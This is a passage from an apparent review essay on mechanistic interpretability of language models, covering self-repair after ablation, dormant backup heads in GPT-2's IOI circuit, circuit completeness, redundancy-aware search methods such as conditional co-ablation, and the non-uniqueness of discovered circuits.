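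A simpler possibility is that self-repair is a side effect of erasure. If later components routinely subtract part of what earlier ones write, removing the earlier output also removes the subtraction, without any component needing to detect damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found a general pattern of this kind, in which a layer's output tends to point partly against the output of the layer before it. As the researchers scaled the earlier output down and then reversed it, the correction changed roughly in proportion. After a full reversal, the next layer pushed back towards the original output, most strongly in early layers, though according to the paper a separate repair mechanism may be responsible. According to *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), this kind of cancellation emerges during training.

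The most ambitious version of the argument comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the signal in these neurons gradually. A dose of 1 left the normal value in place, 0 set it halfway between its values on the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 gave it the value from the opposite version. For 68 of the 81 later neurons and directions they examined, the contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

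contribution = constant + γ · dose

In 52 cases γ was negative, so the contribution rose steadily as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise, which is not what they saw. They also tested GPT-2 small on the IOI task by altering the signal in two of the name movers. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven followed the line, all of them counterweights, including several that earlier work had labelled as backups. Head 10.7 had the largest slope, about seven times the next largest.

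This is good evidence that repair comes from a gradual response already present in the intact model. It is weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear, because a curve predicted the held-out doses considerably better. It also leaves open why training produced the opposition. One explanation McDougall and colleagues considered for copy suppression is that early components learn to copy words too readily and a later head develops to counteract this. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found this order of events in Pythia models and in two GPT-2 training runs. At step 1,500 of the GPT-2 runs, the first MLP's response to a repeated word was already harming performance, while the head that would later suppress such copying still had almost no effect.

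Erasure therefore explains the negative heads and the late MLPs well, without assuming that the model was trained for robustness. The backup heads are harder to explain. Their gradual response is compatible with both iterative refinement and standing opposition, and it is still unclear what signal controls them.

### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce. The model was not trained on such states, so its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda raise this objection to their own results and suggest that many instances of self-repair could be uninteresting by-products of the intervention. For example, when they zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the right answer's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been supporting that answer. No attention head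 or MLP came after it, so only the normalisation scaling factor could have caused the rise.

Mean ablation is milder but can have the same problem. For two name mover heads, Ahmad and colleagues checked whether the head's average value fell between its values on the two prompts of a matched IOI pair. It fell outside that range in 40% of pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9.

Even so, compensation also appears under milder interventions than ablation. Ahmad and colleagues measured gradual responses while keeping the signal between its values on two real prompts. They attributed at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation, although their method reverses a signal rather than deleting it as ablation does, so it doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. Gupta and colleagues found repair after quantisation, a common way to make models cheaper to run by storing their weights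 less precisely. When they reduced the weights of ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's logit difference fell by only 0.54. They deliberately used poor settings, which caused more damage than a well-designed quantiser would, but the heads remained active throughout.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the compensating heads affect the output. They ablated name-copying heads in Pythia-410M that together contributed 0.80 logits, and the logit difference ended up slightly higher than before. When they repeated the ablation but held the backup and suppression heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.73. Most of the repair therefore came from those heads. Their response changes what an ablation measures, though the experiment doesn't show that they exist to provide repair.

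Whatever its cause, self-repair distorts ablation scores. If a head adds 3 to a logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 1, the ablation score understates the head's contribution by two thirds. Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can often tolerate such errors, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out when their scores are too low. Searches are more likely to miss borderline components and any head whose loss the model repairs completely. Rushing and Nanda recommend that researchers avoid zero ablation and hold the normalisation factor fixed, or use path patching. However, fixing the factor removes only one source of repair, because downstream heads and neurons can still respond.

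Researchers also cannot correct the scores by a standard amount, because repair varies between models as well as between tokens. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered about 0.12, partly because its suppression heads were weaker to begin with, leaving less suppression to release.

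If the trend continues, single ablations may be more accurate in large models than the early work on GPT-2 small suggested. But the remaining heads can still react even when overall repair is low. In a separate test on the 12-billion-parameter model, the net response of the other attention heads was only 0.07 logits, yet holding the main responders at their normal outputs increased the damage by about 0.30. There were 34 main responders, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over so many heads may include opposing changes that partly cancel, which would make it easy to overlook in the total.

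## Why tests of one component at a time miss redundant parts

The head in the earlier example adds 3 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 1. Suppose that a single backup head makes up the other 2. Removing only the backup leaves the logit unchanged, since the main head still adds its 3. Removing both lowers the logit by 3. A researcher who tests the heads separately measures drops of 1 and 0, which add up to only a third of the joint effect, and the backup appears to do nothing.

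One formula produces all of these numbers. Let p be 1 if the main (or primary) head is present and 0 if it is missing, and let b do the same for the backup:

contribution to the logit = 3p + 2(1 − p)b

The factor (1 − p) is zero whenever the main head is present, so b then makes no difference.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a similar pattern in the IOI circuit. Intact GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 2.57. Zero-ablating only the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, and zero-ablating only the eight backup heads lowered it by 0.30. Zero-ablating all eleven together lowered it by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 obtained by adding the effects of ablating each head separately. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect roughly matched the sum of the separate effects.

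### What scores on the intact model can't detect

A more sensitive measurement would not necessarily help. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a model that contains a backup that can fully replace the main path and a part that does nothing. While the main path is intact, the backup and the useless part have the same activation. Ablating either one leaves the output unchanged, and the slope of the output with respect to either one is zero. Any score calculated from these three quantities must therefore be the same for both parts.

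The proof covers only scores that treat each part in isolation, and other measurements can help identify real backup heads. Even with the name movers in place, the eight IOI backups attend to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads do. Ranking heads by this attention puts a backup above a randomly chosen other head 96% of the time. Ranking them by how closely their output size varies with that of the name movers does so 93% of the time. The intact model therefore contains evidence of the backups, but a researcher must already know what the main heads do, or at least which heads they are, to use it.

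### Completeness

Wang and colleagues saw that a faithful circuit could still lack its backups, so they also asked whether a circuit was complete. A circuit C is complete if, for every subset K of its parts, removing K from the circuit has the same result as removing K from the full model M:

F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K), for every K in C

Here F is the average logit difference. A circuit that contains only the main head from the example has an F of 3, the same as the full model, so it is perfectly faithful. If K is the main head, removing K lowers F to 0 for the circuit but only to 2 for the model. The difference shows that the circuit is missing the backup.

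The IOI circuit met this standard only in part. Wang and colleagues concluded that their tests supported the circuit but also pointed to gaps in their understanding. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured one such gap by removing the three name movers and comparing how far the logit difference fell in the circuit and in the full model. The two drops differed by 0.47 for a version of the circuit without the backup heads. They still differed by 0.30, more than a tenth of the intact logit difference, for the documented circuit, which includes the backups. So even with the known backups, the circuit does not accurately predict how the model responds to losing its name movers.

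That test used a single choice of K, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, note that later researchers doubted whether a small sample of subsets could give a reliable result. Many of them, including Chen and colleagues, now use a weaker test, in which they remove the entire circuit from the model and check that the behaviour disappears. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

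(m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

which is the faithfulness formula with the rest of the model in place of the circuit. A score of 0 is ideal, because it means that nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour. Arora and colleagues applied the test to subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". About 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and near-perfect completeness in this weaker sense.

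The weaker test would catch the missing backup in the example, because the model would still contribute 2 after losing the main head. But it involves only one removal, so a circuit can pass it and still give the wrong prediction for what happens when someone disables three of its heads and leaves the others running. A researcher needs to know what happens in that case before trying to remove an unwanted behaviour.

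### Pre-emption and overdetermination

Philosophers of causation have long faced the same difficulty. David Lewis's counterfactual account starts from the idea that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Cases with more than one sufficient cause are a problem for this account. In overdetermination, two causes operate and either would have been enough, as with "superb" and "excellent" in the earlier book review example. In pre-emption, one cause acts and prevents a backup from acting, as the main head does in the example.

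*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of overdetermination. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. If we imagine that just one soldier had not fired, the prisoner still dies, so each soldier seems innocent. Their responsibility appears only if we imagine that neither had fired.

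Lewis handled some cases of pre-emption with chains. If the outcome depends on an intermediate event, and that event depends on an earlier one, the earlier event counts as a cause even if the outcome would have occurred without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this reasoning is unsafe in neural networks, where dependence is generally not transitive. An early head might strengthen a name mover, and the name mover might raise the right answer's logit, but the early head could still have no net effect if it strengthens a suppression head equally. Mueller also argues that changing one thing and observing the result will miss some causes when several are each sufficient on their own.

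Pearl and Joseph Halpern instead proposed testing for dependence while holding other things fixed. If we hold the backup head at its normal output, which is close to zero, removing the main head causes the full drop of 3. Gupta and colleagues did much the same in Pythia-410M when they froze the compensating heads during an ablation.

Whether a circuit should include a redundant part depends on what the circuit is for. An explanation of the model's output can leave out a dormant backup, because the backup did not cause that output. An overdetermining part did contribute, even though the output would have been the same without it. A circuit meant to predict the effects of an intervention needs to include both kinds of part.

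Neuroscientists have separated these possibilities by experiment. Hu and colleagues describe a study of a brain area in mice where activity on both sides predicts a movement the animal is about to make. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered soon afterwards. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the animal was due to move. Either side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would have shown that the activity could recover, but not that the recovery depended on the opposite side. The parallel with language models is imperfect, because an ablated head stays ablated and other heads compensate for it.

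### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe redundancy in terms of three logic gates and treat every circuit as a combination of them. Suppose two components send their output to a third. In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if both senders are. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender adds its own share.

The gates a search can find depend on the direction of patching. Noising copies values from the altered run into the normal run, and denoising copies values from the normal run into the altered run. In the table, each of two senders has the value 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered prompt. The table shows how the receiver changes when a researcher patches only one sender.

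| Gate | Noising one sender | Denoising one sender |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, but both find ADDER gates. Most circuit searches use noising. A search that makes permanent deletions, as ACDC does, can still find part of an OR gate. Deleting the first sender does no harm but makes the second essential, so the search keeps the second. Methods that learn which connections to keep also find part of the gate, but methods that estimate effects from a gradient find none of it.

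A preference for small circuits makes a search even more likely to miss redundant parts. Chen and colleagues proved that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every connection from the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate, so it omits exactly the redundant connections. Any one connection from an OR gate is enough, so different runs of a search can return different circuits.

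Chen and colleagues' solution is to run both a noising search and a denoising search and compare the results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some ADDER connections will be misclassified. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function, whereas AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

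Denoising works well for overdetermination, where both senders are active on the normal prompt, but it can miss a dormant backup. The researcher copies a head's output from the normal run into the altered run, which restores almost nothing if the head wrote almost nothing in the normal run. In the numerical example, copying the backup's normal output would not change the logit. To see what the backup can do, the researcher has to remove the main head from the normal run and let the backup recompute its output.

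### The cost of testing parts together

The obvious solution is to ablate components in groups. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating each head in turn takes 2.9 seconds with 48 prompts on one GPU. At that speed, testing every pair would take about three and a half minutes, and every triple less than three hours.

The time needed to test combinations rises quickly with the size of the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and testing each one once takes three minutes. Testing every pair would take about a day, and every triple about a year. Redundant groups can also be much larger than three. The name movers and their backups form a group of eleven, and there are about 9 quadrillion ways to choose eleven heads from GPT-2 small. Testing connections instead of heads is even harder, because the model's 32,491 edges form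 about 528 million pairs.

One-at-a-time tests can also make a circuit too large. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a small network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six internal parts. The output is 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1, an operation called XOR. The parts compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

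The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. Hadad and colleagues use this example to distinguish four senses in which a faithful circuit can be minimal.

| Notion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
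| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | v₁ |

In the locally minimal circuit, v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out, so removing only one of them changes the output, but removing both does not. A researcher who tested the three parts one at a time would conclude that all of them were essential, although v₁ alone produces the same output.

Hadad and colleagues proved what each kind of search guarantees. Many circuit searches are based on a single pass that deletes every part it can, which is guaranteed only to reach a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. Repeating the pass until no single part can be removed produces a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of parts. If adding parts never made a faithful circuit unfaithful, a locally minimal circuit would also be subset-minimal, because any removable group would contain a part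 that could be removed alone. Language models need not satisfy that condition, since they contain attention heads that push the output away from the right answer.

Using software that proves properties of neural networks, Hadad and colleagues certified that a circuit stays close to the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, not just at the points tested. They did this for vision networks, not language models. Even a circuit that is minimal in the strictest sense can leave out other mechanisms that produce the same output. The smallest circuit in the example is v₁ alone, but v₂ and v₄ together compute the same output without it. A language model may likewise have disjoint circuits for one task.

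### Gradient scores and saturation

Gradient scores such as edge attribution patching (EAP) avoid the cost of ablating every connection, but their reliance on slopes makes them particularly poor at finding redundancy. Consider a receiver that adds up two senders but can't exceed 1:

B = min(1, A₁ + A₂)

If both senders are 1, their sum is 2 and B is saturated, so lowering either one slightly leaves B at its maximum. Both slopes are zero, so both senders get a score of zero, although B would fall to 0 without them.

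EAP-IG, which averages the slope over several points between the two inputs, can recover some of the lost effect. If both senders rise together from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each sender then gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change. The improvement depends on the senders moving together. Some versions of the method vary one component and leave the rest at their normal values, so the other sender keeps B saturated and the score is still zero. Arora and colleagues started with a version of this kind, but got better circuits in almost all settings from a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed and needs one backward pass instead of ten.

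Edin and colleagues found a source of saturation inside attention heads. A head uses the softmax function to convert its attention scores into weights that add up to 1. If the score for one position falls, the weights on the others rise. Suppose a head puts half its weight on each of two positions that hold the value 1, and almost none on a third position that holds 0. Ablating the score for either of the first two shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Ablating both scores lowers the output to 0.

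The gradient nearly vanishes for the same reason. Edin and colleagues show that the slope of the model's output z with respect to the attention score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over the other positions k, sₖ is the weight on position k, and gₖ is the effect on z of increasing that weight. If the positions with large weights contribute the same information, the differences gⱼ − gₖ between them are zero. The differences from other positions may be large, but the formula multiplies them by tiny weights. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 in the example, the slope for either of the first two scores is only about 0.005.

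Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's output unchanged but calculates the gradient as if the attention weights were more evenly spread. It raises the softmax temperature, a number that controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. At the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues used, the third weight in the example rises from 0.01 to about 0.07 and the slope at least triples. GIM also holds the normalisation factor fixed, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because the estimate would otherwise count that input twice. For example, if an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts that setting the input to zero would change the product by 360.

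On the MIB benchmark, GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. This is good evidence that GIM ranks components better, but not that it recovers redundant ones. The score averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, so a method can score well by leaving out components that oppose the right answer. On MIB's other measure, which rewards closeness to the full model, GIM scored about the same as EAP-IG.

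The softmax correction may also account for only a small part of the gain. Edin and colleagues tested each modification on the related task of scoring a prompt's words by their influence on the answer. For Google's Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, one faithfulness score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax correction, to 0.37 without the fixed normalisation, and to 0.09 without the halving.

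Edin and colleagues found more direct evidence for the correction in cases they selected because several positions with substantial weight had nearly equal effects on the output. In these cases, ablating the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the two separate ablations would suggest, and the corrected gradient came closer to this joint effect than the ordinary one. They found such cases in every input they examined. But they acknowledge that the joint effect is not always the right one to estimate, because a change earlier in the model may alter only one of the scores. The correction applies to redundancy between positions that a single head attends to, but it does not reveal a second head that would take over if the first were missing.

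### Removing the main heads first

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx) is a method for finding backup heads without testing every combination. The researcher starts with a set of main heads, here the three IOI name movers, and ablates the other 141 heads one at a time in the intact model. They then ablate the main heads together and, with those still missing, repeat the single-head ablations. CoAx ranks the other heads by how much the effect of ablating them grew from the first round to the second.

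In the numerical example, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 2. A useless head's effect stays at 0, and the effect of an important head that does unrelated work doesn't change. CoAx measures the effect on all the model's next-token predictions, so the researcher doesn't need to specify a right answer. The whole procedure takes about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B.

A single comparison captures a head's interactions with the whole removed set. For two heads, the interaction is their joint effect minus their separate effects, which is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2 in the example. With three main heads, a candidate could interact with each of them, with each pair, or with all three. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that removing the main heads changes the candidate's effect by exactly the sum of these interactions. Measuring only pairwise interactions took twice as many runs and identified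 the backups slightly less well.

CoAx, which subtracts a head's effect in the intact model from its effect after the name movers are removed, ranked IOI backups above other heads 94% of the time (a ROC-AUC of 0.941). The best gradient score on the intact model scored 66.5% in the detailed results, though the abstract gives 81.5%. Using only the effects after removal gave 75.8%, so the subtraction matters. How the effect is measured matters less, since an existing gradient score did almost as well as CoAx when the researchers took the same difference. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking was worse than chance, which suggests that CoAx responds to the loss of the name movers and not to damage in general.

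Only four of CoAx's top eight heads were documented backups, and only about six of its top twenty, so the ranking is less precise than these figures suggest. The test may also be circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the same name movers. The researchers therefore drew up a second list of five dormant heads without removing anything, using the heads' attention, weights and small contributions in the intact model. CoAx did even better on this list, at 98.3%, while ablating single heads did slightly worse than chance. Three of the five heads were also on the original list, so the two tests overlap.

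Adding CoAx's top eight heads to the circuit without backups reduced the 0.47 incompleteness gap described earlier to 0.24. (The abstract reports a larger reduction, from 0.75 to 0.21.) Adding eight random heads left the gap at about 0.50. The eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed reduced it more than CoAx's did, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. A circuit can therefore match the model's response to one removal with mostly the wrong parts, which is why Wang and colleagues' definition requires agreement for every subset. When the researchers removed each set of eight from the model along with the name movers, CoAx's selection came closer to reproducing the effect of removing the documented backups.

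Evidence from other models is more mixed. The researchers tested eight models from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on predicting the second half of a repeated random sequence. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads selected by CoAx. The damage was 1.9 to 22 times as great as with ten random heads. But removing CoAx's ten heads did more damage than removing the next ten induction heads in only five of the eight models, and heads chosen by a gradient score on the intact model did slightly more damage on average than CoAx's. Nobody has documented dormant backups in these models, so the test shows that CoAx finds heads that matter to the task, but it doesn't show that other methods would have missed them.

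The main limitation of CoAx is that it needs a set of main heads to start from. The set need not be complete, since any one or two of the name movers the researchers tried worked about as well as all three, but it must be mostly correct. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.94 to 0.74, and starting from the circuit's induction heads gave 0.36, which is worse than chance. The method doesn't address how to choose the main heads automatically. If an earlier search has missed the main mechanism, the researcher has nothing to remove, and the backups stay dormant.

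## Computation spread over many components

Removing the main heads to expose their backups works only if a task has main heads. A model might instead compute the answer by several complete routes at once, or add up small contributions from many parts. A search for a single circuit would fail in either case, but removing parts would affect the two arrangements differently.

Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 3 in all three cases. The backup can supply 2 when the main head is missing, as before. With parallel routes, each route can supply 3, and a later component caps the total at 3. In the spread-out computation, thirty components supply 0.1 each.

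| Arrangement | Removing one part | Removing all parts | One part running alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main head and dormant backup | Falls by 1 (main) or 0 (backup) | Falls by 3 | 3 (main) or 2 (backup) |
| Two complete routes | Falls by 0 | Falls by 3 | 3 |
| Thirty small contributions | Falls by 0.1 | Falls by 3 | 0.1 |

Small contributions, unlike those of backups and parallel routes, add up as expected, but a search may discard each one as negligible. Accuracy can hide how little a part contributes. If a test checks only whether the right name scores higher than the wrong one, a single part that puts the right name ahead by 0.1 passes, and so does the whole model.

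### Two circuits that share 96 edges

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that language models contain several circuits that can each perform the same task, challenging the assumption that each task has a unique or nearly unique mechanism. The paper tests this assumption by searching GPT-2 small for circuits that perform the same task while sharing as few edges as possible.

They adapted a search method called DiscoGP. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, had developed it after finding that circuits from patching-based searches often performed near chance in isolation, while the rest of the model could still do the task. Like Subnetwork Probing, DiscoGP trains a set of numbers that decide what the circuit keeps. It has one for each edge and minimises

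loss = fidelity + λ₁ · sparsity + λ₂ · completeness

The fidelity term penalises a circuit that gets the task wrong, the sparsity term penalises a large circuit, and the completeness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. Chen and colleagues added an overlap term, which penalises edges that an earlier circuit already used. They set all deleted edges to zero, so each circuit had to work without receiving even average values from the rest of the model.

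On the IOI task, the search produced two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Both chose the right name on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other datasets, mostly tests of grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11% and scored at least 91%.

The two IOI circuits mostly connect the same heads and MLPs in different ways. Each uses about 70% of the model's nodes, and 64% of the nodes used by either circuit are in both.

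Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Together, the circuits covered 7,382 edges. Twenty random sets of 929 edges would cover about 14,300 and almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, so the search repeatedly selected some edges even though the loss discouraged this.

They extracted a three-edge circuit from edges that recurred across circuits. It runs from the input embedding to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. On its own, this circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time. This is surprising, because head 10.7 is the copy suppression head, which works against the right answer in the intact model. The likely explanation is that the head's queries and keys receive no input, so it attends equally to every token and lowers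 a name's logit once for each time the name occurs. "John" occurs twice, so the head lowers its logit more and the circuit chooses "Mary". The weights can evidently solve the task this way, but Wang and colleagues found that the intact model solves it quite differently.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable. This apparent redundancy is hard to interpret because the edges form a single chain, so removing one should already break it.

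When they barred all three edges, the search found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names. They take this as further evidence that the three edges are not essential. But the right name is always mentioned first in one half of the split dataset and second in the other, so a circuit could succeed on either half by copying from a fixed position, without working out which name repeats.

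### The argument from superposition

Chen and colleagues attribute these results to superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. Feature directions must then overlap, so many components write a little in any direction that affects the answer. If the effects add up, different sets of edges can have the same total effect. For example, two edges that contribute 0.9 and 0.6 have the same effect as four that contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

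The proof is a counting argument. The number of ways to select edges grows exponentially with the size of the model. Once there are more selections than distinguishable outputs, at least two selections must produce nearly the same output, and with enough selections, some such pair will share few edges. The small difference between their outputs can't change the model's answer if the correct answer's logit leads by a margin γ and every logit changes by less than γ/2.

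The proof's assumptions limit what it shows about real circuits. It ignores normalisation and treats the effects of edges as additive, although the circuits in the experiments delete about 96% of the edges. The counting step shows only that two selections agree with each other, and their agreement with the full model is an assumption.

Every additional prompt multiplies the number of distinguishable outputs. GPT-2 small has 156 edges in the simplified graph that the proof uses. If each measurement can take ten distinguishable values, the counting argument guarantees a match on at most about 45 measurements, such as the logit differences on 45 prompts. The theorem makes non-unique circuits plausible, but the evidence for them must come from the experiments.

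### Did the search find these circuits or build them?

A mask over GPT-2 small has an adjustable switch for every edge, so training it might assemble a working subnetwork that the intact model never uses as a unit. *Break It Down* (2023) raises this concern about its own masks because other researchers had obtained surprising results by training masks on networks with random weights. The paper therefore repeats its procedure on random networks as a control. If the results were the same, the subnetworks would not be evidence of what the trained model had learned.

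The equivalent control here would be to search for IOI circuits in a GPT-2 small with random weights. The existing evidence is less direct. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) tested another method that trains a mask over edges, using two models compiled from known programs. The method recovered the true circuits exactly, so trained masks can find a real mechanism. But a compiled model probably has few extra components that could form an alternative circuit.

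Chen and colleagues also removed each IOI circuit and tested the rest of the model. It chose the right name about 46% of the time, close to chance, which suggests that the model depends on both circuits. However, the search had optimised for this result. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), which applies DiscoGP to speech models, explains that the completeness term pushes the remainder towards random predictions.

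The failure of the remainder also casts doubt on the claim that the model has parallel routes. Removing the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 edges in place. If the larger circuit were a complete route in the intact model, the answer should survive, as it does in the table above. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the larger circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

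Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with different random seeds. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6.4% when they trained the mask only to choose the right name, and 34% when they trained it to match the model's whole output distribution. Much of the variation between circuits therefore came from using an undemanding training objective.

Some of this variation between circuits remains under the stricter objective, and in searches that don't train a mask. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer, it returned circuits averaging 353 edges, with only 174 common to all runs. It is therefore well established that the usual criteria fail to pick out one circuit. The experiments do not show that GPT-2 small runs several complete routes side by side, because many subsets of one spread-out computation could also favour the right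 name.

### Whether any explanation is unique

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit, which let them avoid trained masks. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable (a term from statistics), meaning that only one candidate explanation meets the agreed standard.

One network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computed the XOR of two inputs. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways consistent with their activations.

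They then tried the reverse strategy, proposing an algorithm first and then looking for its steps inside the network. They tested two algorithms for XOR, and both passed a patching test, which checks that the network and the algorithm respond alike. Together, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 ways.

As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond four functions brought no clear further reduction. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so the problem may be less severe in them than the toy networks suggest. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

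Several incompatible explanations may all be good enough for predicting or controlling a network, as Méloux and colleagues point out. The incompatibility is a greater problem for anyone who wants to rule out another mechanism. In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question why one extra node should disqualify an otherwise good explanation.

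### An in-context learning circuit with 189 heads

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give the clearest example of a computation made up of many small contributions. Their prompts contain up to twelve short examples, each followed by a label, and the model must label a new sentence. For instance, pleasant sentences might be labelled "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". They measure the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 makes the right label about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

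In Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, attention heads in the middle layers store the class of each example at its label. About ninety reader heads in later layers compare the new sentence's class with the stored ones and copy the matching label. Another two dozen heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, stop the model from favouring the most recent label by making it less likely.

Removing the most important reader alone lowered the margin by 0.09. Removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Gao and Gao attribute the spread partly to each head's limited strength. No head in the model directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads.

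Limited strength is only part of the explanation. With seventeen of the twenty reader heads removed, quadrupling the output of the other three reduced the loss only from 0.89 to 0.46 when the labels were rare or invented words such as "zorp", and it barely helped with labels such as "foo". The removed heads must carry information that the other three lack. Why training spreads the work in this way is still an open question.

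To test the circuit as a whole, Gao and Gao kept the outputs of 79 of the model's 1,152 heads at the final position and replaced those of the other heads with their outputs from a different prompt. They left earlier positions intact, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them. The margin fell from 1.14 to 0.67 for labels like "zorp" and from 0.55 to 0.27 for labels like "foo". Gao and Gao describe this as keeping about 60% of the margin, although it was only about half for labels like "foo".

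They later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". The resulting circuit of 189 heads did better than the full model on the original prompts and more than doubled its margin for both kinds of label. This shows that the heads are sufficient, but the circuit does not closely match the model because it leaves out many heads that oppose the answer. The match was better with meaningful labels, where the part of the margin that depends on the examples was 2.71 for the circuit and 2.87 for the full model.

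The intact model can do without any single reader or brake, so Gao and Gao do not claim that the circuit is minimal. They did not test whether some of these heads become necessary once others are removed. They describe the readers and brakes as populations and identify the directions each population reads and writes, rather than listing essential heads. Other steps in the same computation are concentrated in fewer heads. For example, two heads carry 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class.

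### Units and architecture

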